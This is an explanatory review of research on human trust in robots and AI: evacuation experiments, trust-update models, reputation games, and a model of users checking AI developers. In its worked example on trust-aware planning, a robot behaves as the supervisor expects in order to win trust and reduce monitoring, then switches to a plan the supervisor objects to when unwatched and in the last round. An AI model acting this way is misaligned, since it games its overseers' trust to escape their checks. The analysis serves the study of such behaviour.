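The best-known evidence of high initial reliance comes from a mock fire in a real building, described by Robinette, Li and colleagues in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers asked volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it first entered the wrong room and circled twice.

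While the volunteers completed a survey and read an article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those 13 to ignore it. This is a small group, and if 80% of people would follow a robot after seeing such mistakes, all 13 would still do so about one time in 18. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people start without trust, or that they stop relying on a robot after one failure.

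The researchers also tried more serious failures, bringing the total to 42 participants. In some cases the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most people did not go back the way they had come.

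It is less clear that these people trusted the robot. 81% said that following it meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that participants inferred this answer from what they had just done. Many had not noticed the exit sign, and someone who sees only one way out is not choosing whether to trust the robot. Several participants explained the danger away as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger.

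Obedience could also explain the result, because the experimenters had already asked everyone to follow this robot once. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, wondered whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. The experiment had no human guide for comparison, so it cannot show whether participants trusted the robot or would have followed anyone who seemed to be in charge.

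The word "overtrust" in the title also overstates some of the evidence. For participants who had seen no mistakes, following an emergency robot to an unfamiliar exit was not obviously wrong. The dark room is a better example of overtrust, because the robot's advice looked bad at the time.

People followed a robot at a similar rate in a later experiment. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning and had a robot offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, who took part alone or in groups, followed the robot's guidance. Wagner worked on both experiments, so the second is not an independent replication.

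People also accommodate unfamiliar robots when there is no emergency. Wagner and colleagues cite another team's study in which a robot outside a locked dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food-delivery robot. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway, though they can hardly have trusted it in Lee and See's sense.

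### When fewer people follow

People relied on robots much less in several other evacuation experiments. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* (2012), 15 volunteers each completed seven simulated evacuations, six of them with a robot. Everyone followed a robot at least twice, but only a third did so every time.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) reports results from a larger set of virtual conditions. A robot first guided participants to a meeting room, with or without making mistakes. In the emergency that followed, either one robot led them to an exit or several stationary robots directed them from point to point. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. The table shows how many participants followed the robots.

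| What participants had seen | One robot led the way | Robots gave directions in turn |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

When one robot led the way, an earlier mistake reduced following by 15 percentage points, and the crowd reduced it by 30. Participants may have treated other people's behaviour as stronger evidence than the robot's record. The volunteers in the 2016 experiment had a robot in front of them and no crowd to contradict it, which were the conditions most favourable to following.

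Neither the virtual nor the physical rates can serve as a general estimate of initial trust. The physical robot and real smoke might explain the higher rates in the mock fire, since stress may make people focus on the most obvious route, an effect that virtual emergencies would not reproduce. But the same review mentions a physical robot, built by another team, that persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. The review also describes mixed results from attempts to confirm simulation findings in physical experiments.

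### No trust as a starting assumption

People can trust a robot they have no history with. Most people in these experiments who met a robot without a warning about its motives were willing to rely on it, unless something else, such as a fleeing crowd, gave them a reason not to. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) concludes more broadly that people tend to overtrust robots. That seems too general, given that rates of following range from 2% to 100%. People bring expectations to a first encounter, and they also respond to a robot's label, to whoever introduces it and to the alternatives they notice.

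The assumption is more reasonable as a rule for supervisors, because an unfamiliar robot has no record to justify relying on it. People can rely on it anyway, so a calculated monitoring rate is most useful to those who would otherwise watch too little, as nine of the 32 students did on their first attempt.

Assuming that people start with little trust would be a poor starting point for a robot that plans around a person's trust. The robot would spend time earning trust that the person may already have, and it would overlook the danger that the person will follow it when it is wrong. If its initial belief gave high trust a probability of zero, seeing the person follow bad directions would not correct the error, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero. It would do better to start by giving every level of trust some probability and to update these probabilities as it sees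 whether the person watches, intervenes or follows.

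## What changes when the encounter is repeated?

In a single encounter, a robot that departs from the expected plan risks only an interruption. If it will work for the same person again, it also risks closer monitoring next time. A robot that looks ahead may therefore choose a less efficient plan today.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented costs and reduces the planning model in *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) from four levels of trust to two. A robot does one task per round for a supervisor, who watches half the time when their trust is low and never when it is high.

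In each round the robot chooses between two plans. The plan the supervisor expects, which researchers call an explicable plan, costs the robot 14. The other plan costs 10 if nobody watches and 16 if the supervisor catches the robot and stops it.

Following the plan the supervisor expects always raises low trust to high. The plan that is easier for the robot does so only when the supervisor isn't watching and sees only the finished job. If they see the robot carrying out that plan, trust stays low. High trust stays high because a supervisor who has it never watches, and so sees nothing that would lower it.

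Suppose trust is low and there is only one round. The cheap plan costs 10 half the time and 16 the other half, an average of 13, so the robot prefers it to the expected plan at 14. With two rounds, the choice in the first round changes:

| Plan in the first round | Cost of the first round | Average cost of the second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected plan | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Cheap plan | 13 | 11.5 | 24.5 |

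If the robot follows the expected plan in the first round, trust is certain to be high in the second, and the robot can then run the lower-cost plan unwatched at a cost of 10. If it runs the lower-cost plan first, trust is high only half the time, so the second round costs either 10 or 13, an average of 11.5. Starting with the expected plan therefore adds 1 to the cost of the first round but saves an average of 1.5 in the second.

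### What trust is worth to the robot

When the encounter is repeated, the value of high trust to the robot depends on how many rounds are left. High trust is worth nothing with no rounds left, saves the robot 3 with one round left (10 instead of 13), and saves it 4 with two or more. It can never save more than 4, because a robot facing low trust can always gain high trust by accepting 14 instead of 10 once.

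The expected plan raises the chance of winning trust from one half to certainty. It therefore gains the robot half of what trust will be worth in the next round, at a price of 1. If a discount factor γ reduces the value of later savings, the two-round robot should build trust only if

γ × ½ × 3 > 1,

which means that γ must exceed 2/3. At a discount factor of 0.9, building trust costs 23 in total and the cheap plan 23.35. At 0.5, the figures are 19 and 18.75, and the robot should take the cheap plan both times.

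A longer series makes the robot more willing to invest in trust. The discount factor only has to exceed about 0.53 with three rounds, and 0.5 with no final round. Zahedi and Sreedharan point out that designers can use discounting to control how aggressively a robot pursues trust. The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. In that case, the two-round result means that the robot should invest in trust only if it is more than two-thirds likely to meet the supervisor again.

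In this example, planning ahead has only a slightly lower total cost than acting myopically, which means ignoring how the robot's actions change trust. Over ten rounds without discounting, a robot that builds trust in the first round and then switches to the lower-cost plan has a total cost of 104. A myopic robot takes the lower-cost plan every time and has a total cost of about 106, because it soon gains trust in a round when nobody is watching. A robot that always follows the expected plan has a total cost of 140.

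In this example, looking one round ahead changes the robot's first choice only if the penalty for getting caught is between about 15.3 and 18. With a larger penalty, even the myopic robot would choose the expected plan when trust was low. With a smaller one, the two-round planner would also choose the cheap plan.

### The last round

In the last round, the robot takes the easier plan whether trust is high or low, because it has no later use for trust. If trust is still low, the robot stops trying to earn it and accepts an even chance of being caught. In the example, trust can't still be low after the robot follows an expected plan, because doing so always wins trust, but a real supervisor might take longer to convince.

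The robot's good behaviour in earlier rounds is therefore poor evidence of what it will do in the last one. A designer could change this by rewarding the robot for the trust that remains at the end. In the example, any reward above 2 would keep the robot following the expected plan when trust is low. It would not stop the robot from choosing the easier plan when trust is already high, because a supervisor who never looks will go on trusting it.

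### When the person also thinks ahead

All these results depend on a supervisor who watches half the time or never and doesn't ask what the robot is planning. The robot is therefore the only decision-maker in the problem.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that if a game has a fixed end and everyone can see all the earlier moves, each player should assign probabilities to every later choice and work backwards from the end. A trust-aware planner does this instead of looking for a Nash equilibrium, using probabilities from its trust-behaviour model.

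Now suppose the supervisor objects to the lower-cost plan and knows the robot's costs. The trust boundary for these costs is two thirds, so in a single round the robot keeps to the expected plan only if the supervisor watches more than two thirds of the time. A supervisor who can work this out will keep watching in the last round, however well the robot has behaved. But then trust earned in the second-to-last round doesn't reduce the robot's costs in the last, so the robot has no reason to earn it. The supervisor can foresee this and will watch in the second-to-last round too. The same argument applies to every earlier round.

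This reasoning is called backward induction. The planner uses it too, since its two-round calculation starts from the costs of the second round. But in the game, the supervisor also adjusts to what they foresee, and this removes the value of trust.

The standard example comes from the economist Selten, and *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) restates it. A chain store faces a fixed number of possible competitors, one after another. When a competitor enters the market, the store can share it or start a price war that hurts both. The store will share with the last competitor because nobody is left to deter, so the last competitor will enter. A price war against the second-to-last competitor would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first, even though fighting early seems a sensible way to frighten off the rest.

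The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know the number of rounds and are certain of each other's payoffs and rationality, they defect in every round.

### Reputation

People often cooperate in such games anyway, and Kreps and Wilson found that a small doubt about a player's motives can make this rational. Suppose competitors think there is a slight chance that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store will then fight early entrants, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary.

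In one example, a competitor gains 0.5 from entering peacefully and loses 0.5 in a price war. If competitors believe there is a one-in-ten chance that the store likes to fight, all but the last three are certain to stay out. A one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep competitors out while more than ten remain.

The store must also care enough about the future for its reputation to be worth protecting. A price war costs the store 1 now. If each competitor who stays away is worth *a*, the store can later gain at most *a*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is again the discount factor. This exceeds 1 only if γ is greater than 1/(*a* + 1). When *a* is 2, a store with a discount factor below one third gives in to the first competitor.

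Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) applied the idea to cooperation in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. One player thinks the other might be committed to tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move. If the other player is in fact purely selfish, that player gains by imitating tit-for-tat. They proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game.

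That limit can be high. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the victim loses 1. With a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, the formula from Kreps and colleagues guarantees cooperation only while more than 73 rounds remain, and only in equilibria that the players could not both improve on. They note that the bound is loose, so cooperation may last much longer, but the theorem does not guarantee any cooperation between a supervisor and a robot that will work together for ten tasks.

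A robot can have a reputation in this sense only if the supervisor is unsure what its designers built it to do. If the supervisor knows it minimises its own costs, seeing it follow the expected plan in the first round gives them no information about what it will do in the last. If the supervisor thinks it might be a robot that always follows the expected plan, a cost-minimising robot can benefit from behaving like one. Reputation then improves behaviour in the early rounds, but the supervisor learns less from that behaviour because both kinds of robot act alike.

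Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with an eight-round lending game. In each round, a lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan either repaid it or kept the money. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but there was a small, controlled chance that a borrower would earn more by repaying. The theory predicts that even borrowers who would rather keep the money repay in early rounds and default increasingly often towards the end.

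After many repetitions, people behaved roughly like this, except that borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders privately believed there was an additional 17% chance that a borrower preferred to repay, but that figure came from the behaviour it was meant to explain. When other experimenters changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted in a direction that the theory did not predict and that such a private belief could not explain.

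### Endings that nobody knows

Backward induction must start from a last round. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible if the players' shared knowledge of the number of rounds is even slightly incomplete.

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó) reports an experiment on how much knowing when a game will end affects people's cooperation. In it, 390 students played prisoner's dilemmas for money. Some played games of exactly four rounds. Others rolled a die after each round and had a three-in-four chance of continuing, so their games also lasted four rounds on average. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices after players had three games to learn.

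| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die decides whether to continue | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Exactly four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |

Students who knew the fourth round was the last cooperated in it about as rarely as students who played only once. But over a third of them had cooperated in the first round, although strict backward induction predicts that nobody would. People seem to respond to a known ending mainly as it approaches.

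Dal Bó also found that cooperation depends on whether further rounds are likely enough to outweigh the temptation to defect. With a 0.5 chance of continuing, both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds under one set of payoffs and in 3.2% under another. The first set can sustain cooperation if the chance of continuing is at least about 0.45, while the second requires about 0.54. The 2/3 in the robot example is the same kind of threshold.

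A random ending would also remove the robot's switch in the last round. If the chance of another round stays the same from round to round and is greater than one half, the robot in the worked example follows the expected plan whenever trust is low.

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared people with language models in an investment game. People sent about half their points when they played once and over 60% at the start of a repeated game. ChatGPT-4 and Claude also exchanged more in the repeated game, but Bard, a discontinued Google model, did not.

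### Trusting or checking an AI system

The models so far contain either a person who follows a fixed rule or two players who reason perfectly. In *Trust or Check* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), people instead copy whatever has worked for others. The model has a population of users and a population of AI developers. A user and a developer interact for several rounds, and strategies with higher payoffs spread through each population.

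Bashir and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring, which makes it a form of reliance in the sense of Lee and See. Developers make either a safe system, which costs them extra, or an unsafe one, for which they may pay a penalty. Users choose among five strategies. In the main simulations, a safe system is worth 4 to the user per round and an unsafe one −0.8, and an interaction lasts ten rounds. If a check costs 0.5, users earn the following averages per round:

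| User's strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the system, never check | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Never use the system | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round and stop using the system if it was unsafe | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| As above, but after three safe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| As above, but after three unsafe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 3.50 | −0.32 |

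A developer earns 4 per round from each user of its system, and making the system safe costs 0.5 per round. If the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. The unsafe developer earns 3.9 only once from a user who checks, because that user then leaves. Repetition makes checking effective here because a safe developer earns 7 from such a user over just two rounds.

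Safety is more profitable for developers than unsafe development as long as at least about 11% of users check the system and the rest use it without checking. But when developers are safe, the users who never check earn the most, so others copy them. Checking can then become too rare to deter unsafe development.

The analysis finds three simple outcomes that can last:

- Nobody uses AI and developers make it unsafe. This is stable if unsafe systems harm users.
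- Everybody uses unsafe AI. This is stable if unsafe systems still benefit users somewhat and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everybody uses safe AI. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

In simulations with a penalty of 0.1, well below the cost of safety, the results depended on the cost of checking. When this cost was low, developers quickly switched to safe development. At a cost of 0.5, safe and unsafe development alternated in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and use of the systems collapsed.

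The safe period with low-cost checks may not last. The paper's stability conditions rule out any stable state in which every developer is safe when the penalty is this low and checking has any cost.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error from their own results. In this version, safe development continued at higher checking costs and collapsed only at a cost of 2. The learners occasionally tried strategies at random, so some checking continued. When they experimented more often, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2, but when they learned faster, safe development had disappeared by a cost of 1.5.

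Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe, widely used AI requires both meaningful penalties and affordable checks. The case for penalties is stronger, because in the stable safe outcome nobody checks and only the penalty keeps developers building safe systems. When unsafe systems harm users, the outcome in which nobody uses AI is also stable, and checks by users make the population more likely to reach the safe outcome instead.

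Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats all users alike and represents regulators only by the size of the penalty. A more serious limitation for questions of trust is that each developer is either safe or unsafe for the whole interaction. No developer can behave well for three rounds until users relax and then cut corners, as the robot in the worked example does. Users who check less often after a good record are therefore never harmed by doing so in the model, which probably makes that strategy look safer than it is.

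### Betrayal in a repeated trust game

Paeng, Wu and Boerkoel (2016), in *Human-Robot Trust and Cooperation Through a Game Theoretic Framework*, tested how people react when a cooperative partner lets them down. They recruited 229 people online to play a 16-round game, without telling them the number of rounds. In each round, both players received 10 coins, decided how many to entrust to the other, and then chose whether to keep or return the coins entrusted to them. Returned coins doubled in value.

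Everyone played against the same program, but half were told their opponent was a robot and half were told it was a human. The program began by entrusting three coins and entrusted more as the game went well. It returned the participant's coins unless the participant had kept the program's coins twice in a row. In round 8, it kept the participant's coins even if the participant had done nothing wrong.

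After this betrayal, people tended to regain their trust in the "robot" but not in the "human", as measured by how many coins they entrusted. They returned coins at nearly the same rate to both, so they seem to have reacted by risking less rather than by retaliating. Paeng and colleagues conclude that people trusted the robot more throughout. However, the statistical test they report is for a difference in how the number of coins entrusted changed from round to round, so it supports their claim about recovery better than the one about overall trust.

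The opponent was only labelled a robot, and the two groups played for different reasons. Participants with a "robot" opponent mainly wanted to collect coins, while those with a "human" opponent mainly wanted to win. Someone who wants to win has less reason to entrust coins to a rival after a betrayal, so the difference may reflect competition between people rather than a special willingness to forgive robots.

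## How does trust rise and fall, and how can that be modelled?

The worked example assumed that a single good round could win a supervisor's trust completely. Real trust usually changes in smaller steps, and a robot that plans around it needs a rule for their size. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, draw three regularities from earlier experiments:

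- Continuity: trust after an outcome depends heavily on trust before it.
- Negativity bias: a failure usually changes trust more than a success does.
- Stabilisation: trust settles as the person gains experience with the same machine.

Negativity bias means that each failure affects trust more than each success, but a robot that fails occasionally can still gain trust overall. If each success adds 1 point and each failure removes 1.5, a robot that succeeds eight times in ten gains 8 points and loses 3. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) found that total trust gains exceeded total losses in every simulated scenario, even though negative events had 1.5 times the impact. The team with an unreliable robot had the highest trust and the worst performance.

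Early outcomes seem to change trust the most. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which trust fell most sharply after the first failure and less after later ones. This may be because people have little other evidence about the robot at first and later learn to expect its mistakes. The paper also describes professional dancers who gradually came to trust a robot that moved unpredictably, as they got better at anticipating its movements.

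In *Modelling Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions* (Ahmad, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2023), people played a trust game with a small humanoid robot in four sessions on one day. Trust was significantly higher in the fourth session than in the first, but did not change significantly between the second and the fourth.

### Linear models

One of the earliest models is a time series that Lee and Moray published in 1992. It calculates trust from its previous level, the performance of the task and whether the automation has just failed. A simplified version is

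new trust = *a* × old trust + *b* × performance − *c* × failure,

where "failure" is 1 if the machine failed and 0 if it did not. A large *c* produces negativity bias. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, determines how long an outcome matters. If *a* is 0.8, a failure that lowers trust by 0.2 still lowers it by 0.16 one step later, but by only about 0.07 after five steps.

Ahmad and colleagues use a related rule, in which trust moves part of the way towards the person's experience of the robot:

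new trust = old trust + γ × (experience − old trust).

Here γ is a learning rate, not a discount factor. If trust is 0.5, experience is 0.9 and γ is 0.25, trust rises to 0.6. Trust falls whenever experience is below the current level of trust, so the same mediocre result can reduce trust in someone who trusts the robot a great deal and increase it in someone who doesn't.

These rules give one exact prediction, but two people can react differently to the same failure. A linear Gaussian model therefore predicts a range:

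new trust ~ Normal(*a* × old trust + *b*, σ²).

The values of *a*, *b* and σ depend on what has just happened. Suppose that after a failure *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0 and σ is 0.05. If someone's trust was 0.5, it will most likely fall to about 0.4, and about two thirds of such people will end up between 0.35 and 0.45. Chen and colleagues use this kind of rule for their table-clearing robot.

Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, 2015) adds evidence from the person's behaviour. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain quantities affect one another from one step to the next. Trust is a hidden quantity that changes with the machine's performance and affects whether the supervisor intervenes. A failure lowers the model's estimate of trust because failures reduce trust, and an intervention lowers it because people with low trust intervene more often.

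Guo and Yang object that linear rules don't capture how trust stabilises as people gain experience with a robot. If two people trust the robot equally, a rule with fixed coefficients predicts that a failure will affect them equally, even if one has seen the robot work a hundred times and the other only once. The predictions can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the modeller has to cap them at those limits.

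### The Beta model

Guo and Yang's alternative keeps two running totals, α for good experience with the machine and β for bad experience. The totals define a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, and its average is the predicted level of trust:

trust = α / (α + β).

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, give the update rule as

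new α = α + *w*ₛ × *p*

new β = β + *w*f × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the robot's performance, from 0 for a failure to 1 for a success. The gains *w*ₛ and *w*f set how much a success and a failure add to the totals. (The 2021 paper by Guo and colleagues prints the two cases the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

In their 2021 simulations, Guo and colleagues set the gains to 10 for a success and 20 for a failure. One starting point was α = 50 and β = 100, which gives a trust of 50/150, or 0.33. From there, a success raises trust to 60/160, or 0.375, and a failure lowers it to 50/170, or 0.29. The table includes two other starting points with the same gains.

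| Starting totals (α, β) | Trust at the start | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 100 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.294 |
| 100, 50 | 0.667 | 0.688 | 0.588 |
| 1,000, 500 | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.658 |

A failure adds twice as much to the totals as a success, but it does not always change trust more. When trust starts at 0.333, a success raises it by 0.042 and a failure lowers it by 0.039. When trust starts at 0.667 with the same amount of experience, a failure changes it almost four times as much as a success.

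People who trust a machine learn more from a failure than from a success. Even if the two gains were equal, a failure would change trust α/β times as much as a success, or four times as much when trust is 0.8. Some of the negativity bias in experiments may therefore be ordinary learning by people who expected the machine to work. To show that people give failures extra weight, a study would have to compare the effects of failures and successes at the same level of trust and allow for this difference.

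The last row of the table shows stabilisation. Trust is again 0.667, but the person has ten times as much experience, so a failure lowers trust by less than 0.01.

The model explains why early outcomes cause larger changes, but it cannot represent a first impression that lasts. The totals do not record the order of events, so trust after a hundred tasks is the same whether a failure came on the first task or the fiftieth. A linear model with *a* below 1 gives recent outcomes the most weight, so it cannot represent a lasting first impression either.

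If the robot succeeds with a fixed probability *r*, trust in the Beta model eventually approaches

*r* × *w*ₛ / (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*f).

With gains of 10 for each success and 20 for each failure, trust settles at 0.67 for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time and at 0.82 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. If calibrated trust means trust equal to the success rate, a person who weighs failures more heavily than successes never reaches it, because their trust settles too low however long they work with the robot.

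### How accurate are the predictions?

Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on data from 39 people who steered simulated drones while an imperfect detector looked for threats. The detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person completed 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. The model predicted each person's remaining ratings from their first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and the other 38 people's data.

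On a scale from 0 to 1, Guo and Yang's model had a root-mean-square error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. This measure gives large errors extra weight. Guo and Yang attribute their model's advantage mainly to its accounting for stabilisation, since most people's trust ratings varied at first and then levelled off.

The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang removed the behavioural evidence it was designed to use. They kept only the machine's record so that all the models had the same information. They also didn't compare the models with the simplest prediction, that trust will stay at its last reported level. That prediction could do well when most people's trust levels off.

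Accuracy also depends on how often the person reports their trust. The Beta model's error fell to 0.059 with a report every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Lengthening the initial series of ratings from five to forty helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068.

A robot that can't ask people how much they trust it may be able to estimate this from their body language. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) trained several machine-learning models to predict which robot movements people preferred during a shared chemistry task. The best, which combined the votes of several models, identified the preferred movement 84% of the time. The models predicted preference rather than level of trust, and someone can prefer one of two movements without trusting the robot to perform either.

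### Trust that depends on the task

*Multi-task trust transfer for human-robot interaction* (Soh and colleagues, 2020) models trust as a function that gives a separate level for every task.

Their model uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar inputs have similar values. When the robot completes one task, trust changes for other tasks in proportion to how similar they are. For the first observation, the core of the calculation is

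change in trust for task B = similarity of A and B × change in trust for task A.

Suppose a robot's success with a bottle raises trust in its handling of bottles by 0.2. Trust then rises by 0.16 for a can, if its similarity to a bottle is 0.8, and by only 0.04 for a wine glass, if its similarity is 0.2. Soh and colleagues combine this weighting by similarity with a recurrent neural network, which learns from data how to update a memory of past events.

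Task-dependent trust affects which actions a robot should choose. In the warehouse example, a robot won permission to move a fragile parcel by first moving a sturdy one. If the person thinks the two jobs require different skills, moving the sturdy parcel does little to convince them that the robot can handle the fragile one, and the robot would do better to start with something moderately fragile.

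### Trust as a belief about the machine

The models so far estimate trust by counting successes and failures. But a person might distrust a robot that always finishes the job, because it works in a strange way or serves somebody else. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) therefore derives trust from what the person believes about the machine.

The person has a standard that the machine should meet, which the paper calls a contract, and considers several possible descriptions of the machine. Trust increases with the probability that the machine will meet the standard:

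P(meets the standard) = sum over all descriptions of P(meets the standard, given the description) × P(description).

Suppose a person thinks a robot is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong robot would place a heavy block correctly 95% of the time and a weak one 5% of the time, so the person gives this robot a 50% chance of success. If they see it lift the block, they become almost certain that it is strong, and their estimate rises to nearly 95%. One informative event can change trust far more than it could in the Beta model for a person who already has a lot of experience with the robot. An explanation can also change trust before the robot does anything, by changing what the person believes the robot is like.

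This account defines calibrated trust directly: the person's probability should equal the machine's true probability of meeting the standard. It also separates trust from reliance. The person accepts the machine's decision if

P × benefit of success − (1 − P) × cost of failure > −cost of refusing.

If a person gains 10 from success, loses 20 from failure and loses 5 by refusing, they accept when P is above 0.5. If the loss from failure rises to 95, P must exceed about 0.86. Two people with the same trust can therefore choose differently if they have different amounts to lose.

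Zahedi and colleagues tested the account with 123 people online. Each participant read about a robot, filled in a 15-question trust questionnaire, watched a video of the robot at work and answered similar questions again. The questionnaire measured three kinds of trust, following Lee and See: trust in the robot's performance, in its process (how it works) and in its purpose. There were three scenarios, each with a good and a bad version:

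- Performance: the robot either lifted a heavy block into place or failed to lift it.
- Process: the robot was supposed to put a purple block in a bowl in the easiest way. It either took the accessible block or first removed two red blocks to reach another purple one underneath.
- Purpose: the robot helped one of two competitors stack blocks, either the participant's friend or the friend's rival.

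Trust rose after all the good versions. It fell significantly after the robot failed to lift the heavy block, most of all on the questions about performance. In the process scenario, however, trust rose even after the bad version, by 1.21 standard deviations on the performance questions but only 0.1 on the process questions. Participants had apparently been unsure whether the robot could do the job, and the video showed that it could. The robot's roundabout method may have limited the increase.

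When the robot helped the rival, trust fell, but not significantly. This is surprising, because the robot had worked against the participant's wishes. The questionnaire may be partly responsible, because none of its questions about purpose is directly about whose side the robot is on. One, for example, is about whether the participant has faith that the robot will complete the task when they are unsure. The analysis also treated the answers before and after the video as if they came from different people, which probably made changes harder to detect.

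The results support the idea that trust follows beliefs, but they do not test the formula's numbers. Zahedi and colleagues predicted only the direction of each change, and they were wrong about the bad process, where trust increased. The account can explain this if participants became more confident of the robot's ability, but then it needs a measure of what they believed beforehand. A model that counts only successes would have predicted the increase without this assumption.

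### Repairing trust after a failure

After a failure, a robot can also explain itself, apologise or deny responsibility. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared such repairs in a simulated hospital. In each of 60 trials, participants either sent a robot to deliver medicine or steered it themselves, and then did a counting task. The robot succeeded on 75% of the deliveries it made alone. After each failure it gave one of four messages:

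- a short explanation, such as having mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, which also said what had been done to fix the problem
- an apology with a promise that it would not happen again
- a denial, such as claiming that nobody was there to receive the delivery.

The researchers analysed the choices of 16 people with an input-output hidden Markov model. Like a POMDP, this model has a hidden state, which here is low or high trust. The observations are whether the person sends the robot. "Input-output" means that events, here outcomes and messages, affect the chance that the state changes. A standard algorithm searches for the probabilities that make the observed choices most likely.

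According to the fitted model, people with high trust sent the robot on every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones, while people with low trust sent it on 51% of simple deliveries and 46% of complex ones. The table shows how each event affected trust.

| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
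| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Person steers the robot | 0.14 | 0 |

Denial was the best message for keeping trust high, and the long explanation was the best for restoring it. But a success was twice as likely as the long explanation to restore trust, and a person with low trust would still need to see about five successes on average before their trust became high.

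These differences between messages are uncertain. Even if participants had sent the robot every time, it would have failed only about 240 times, or 60 times per message, and those failures were divided between people with high trust and people with low trust. The gap between 0.10 and 0.04 may therefore reflect only a few cases. The robot also never stayed silent after a failure, so the study cannot show that any message was better than none. Promises may have done badly because every trial introduced a robot with a new name, so the robot that promised to do better would not return.

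The last row probably doesn't show a real effect of steering. People with high trust almost always sent the robot, so someone who chose to steer had probably already lost trust. The model places that loss after the choice because it lets trust change only between trials.

To check whether the hidden state represented trust, the researchers compared it with participants' trust ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The model's median probability of high trust rose with the ratings and passed 0.5 at a rating of about 5. The comparison used averages over three trials and excluded one person who always gave the same rating. It shows that the state follows reported trust across the group, but not how accurately it would follow one person's trust.

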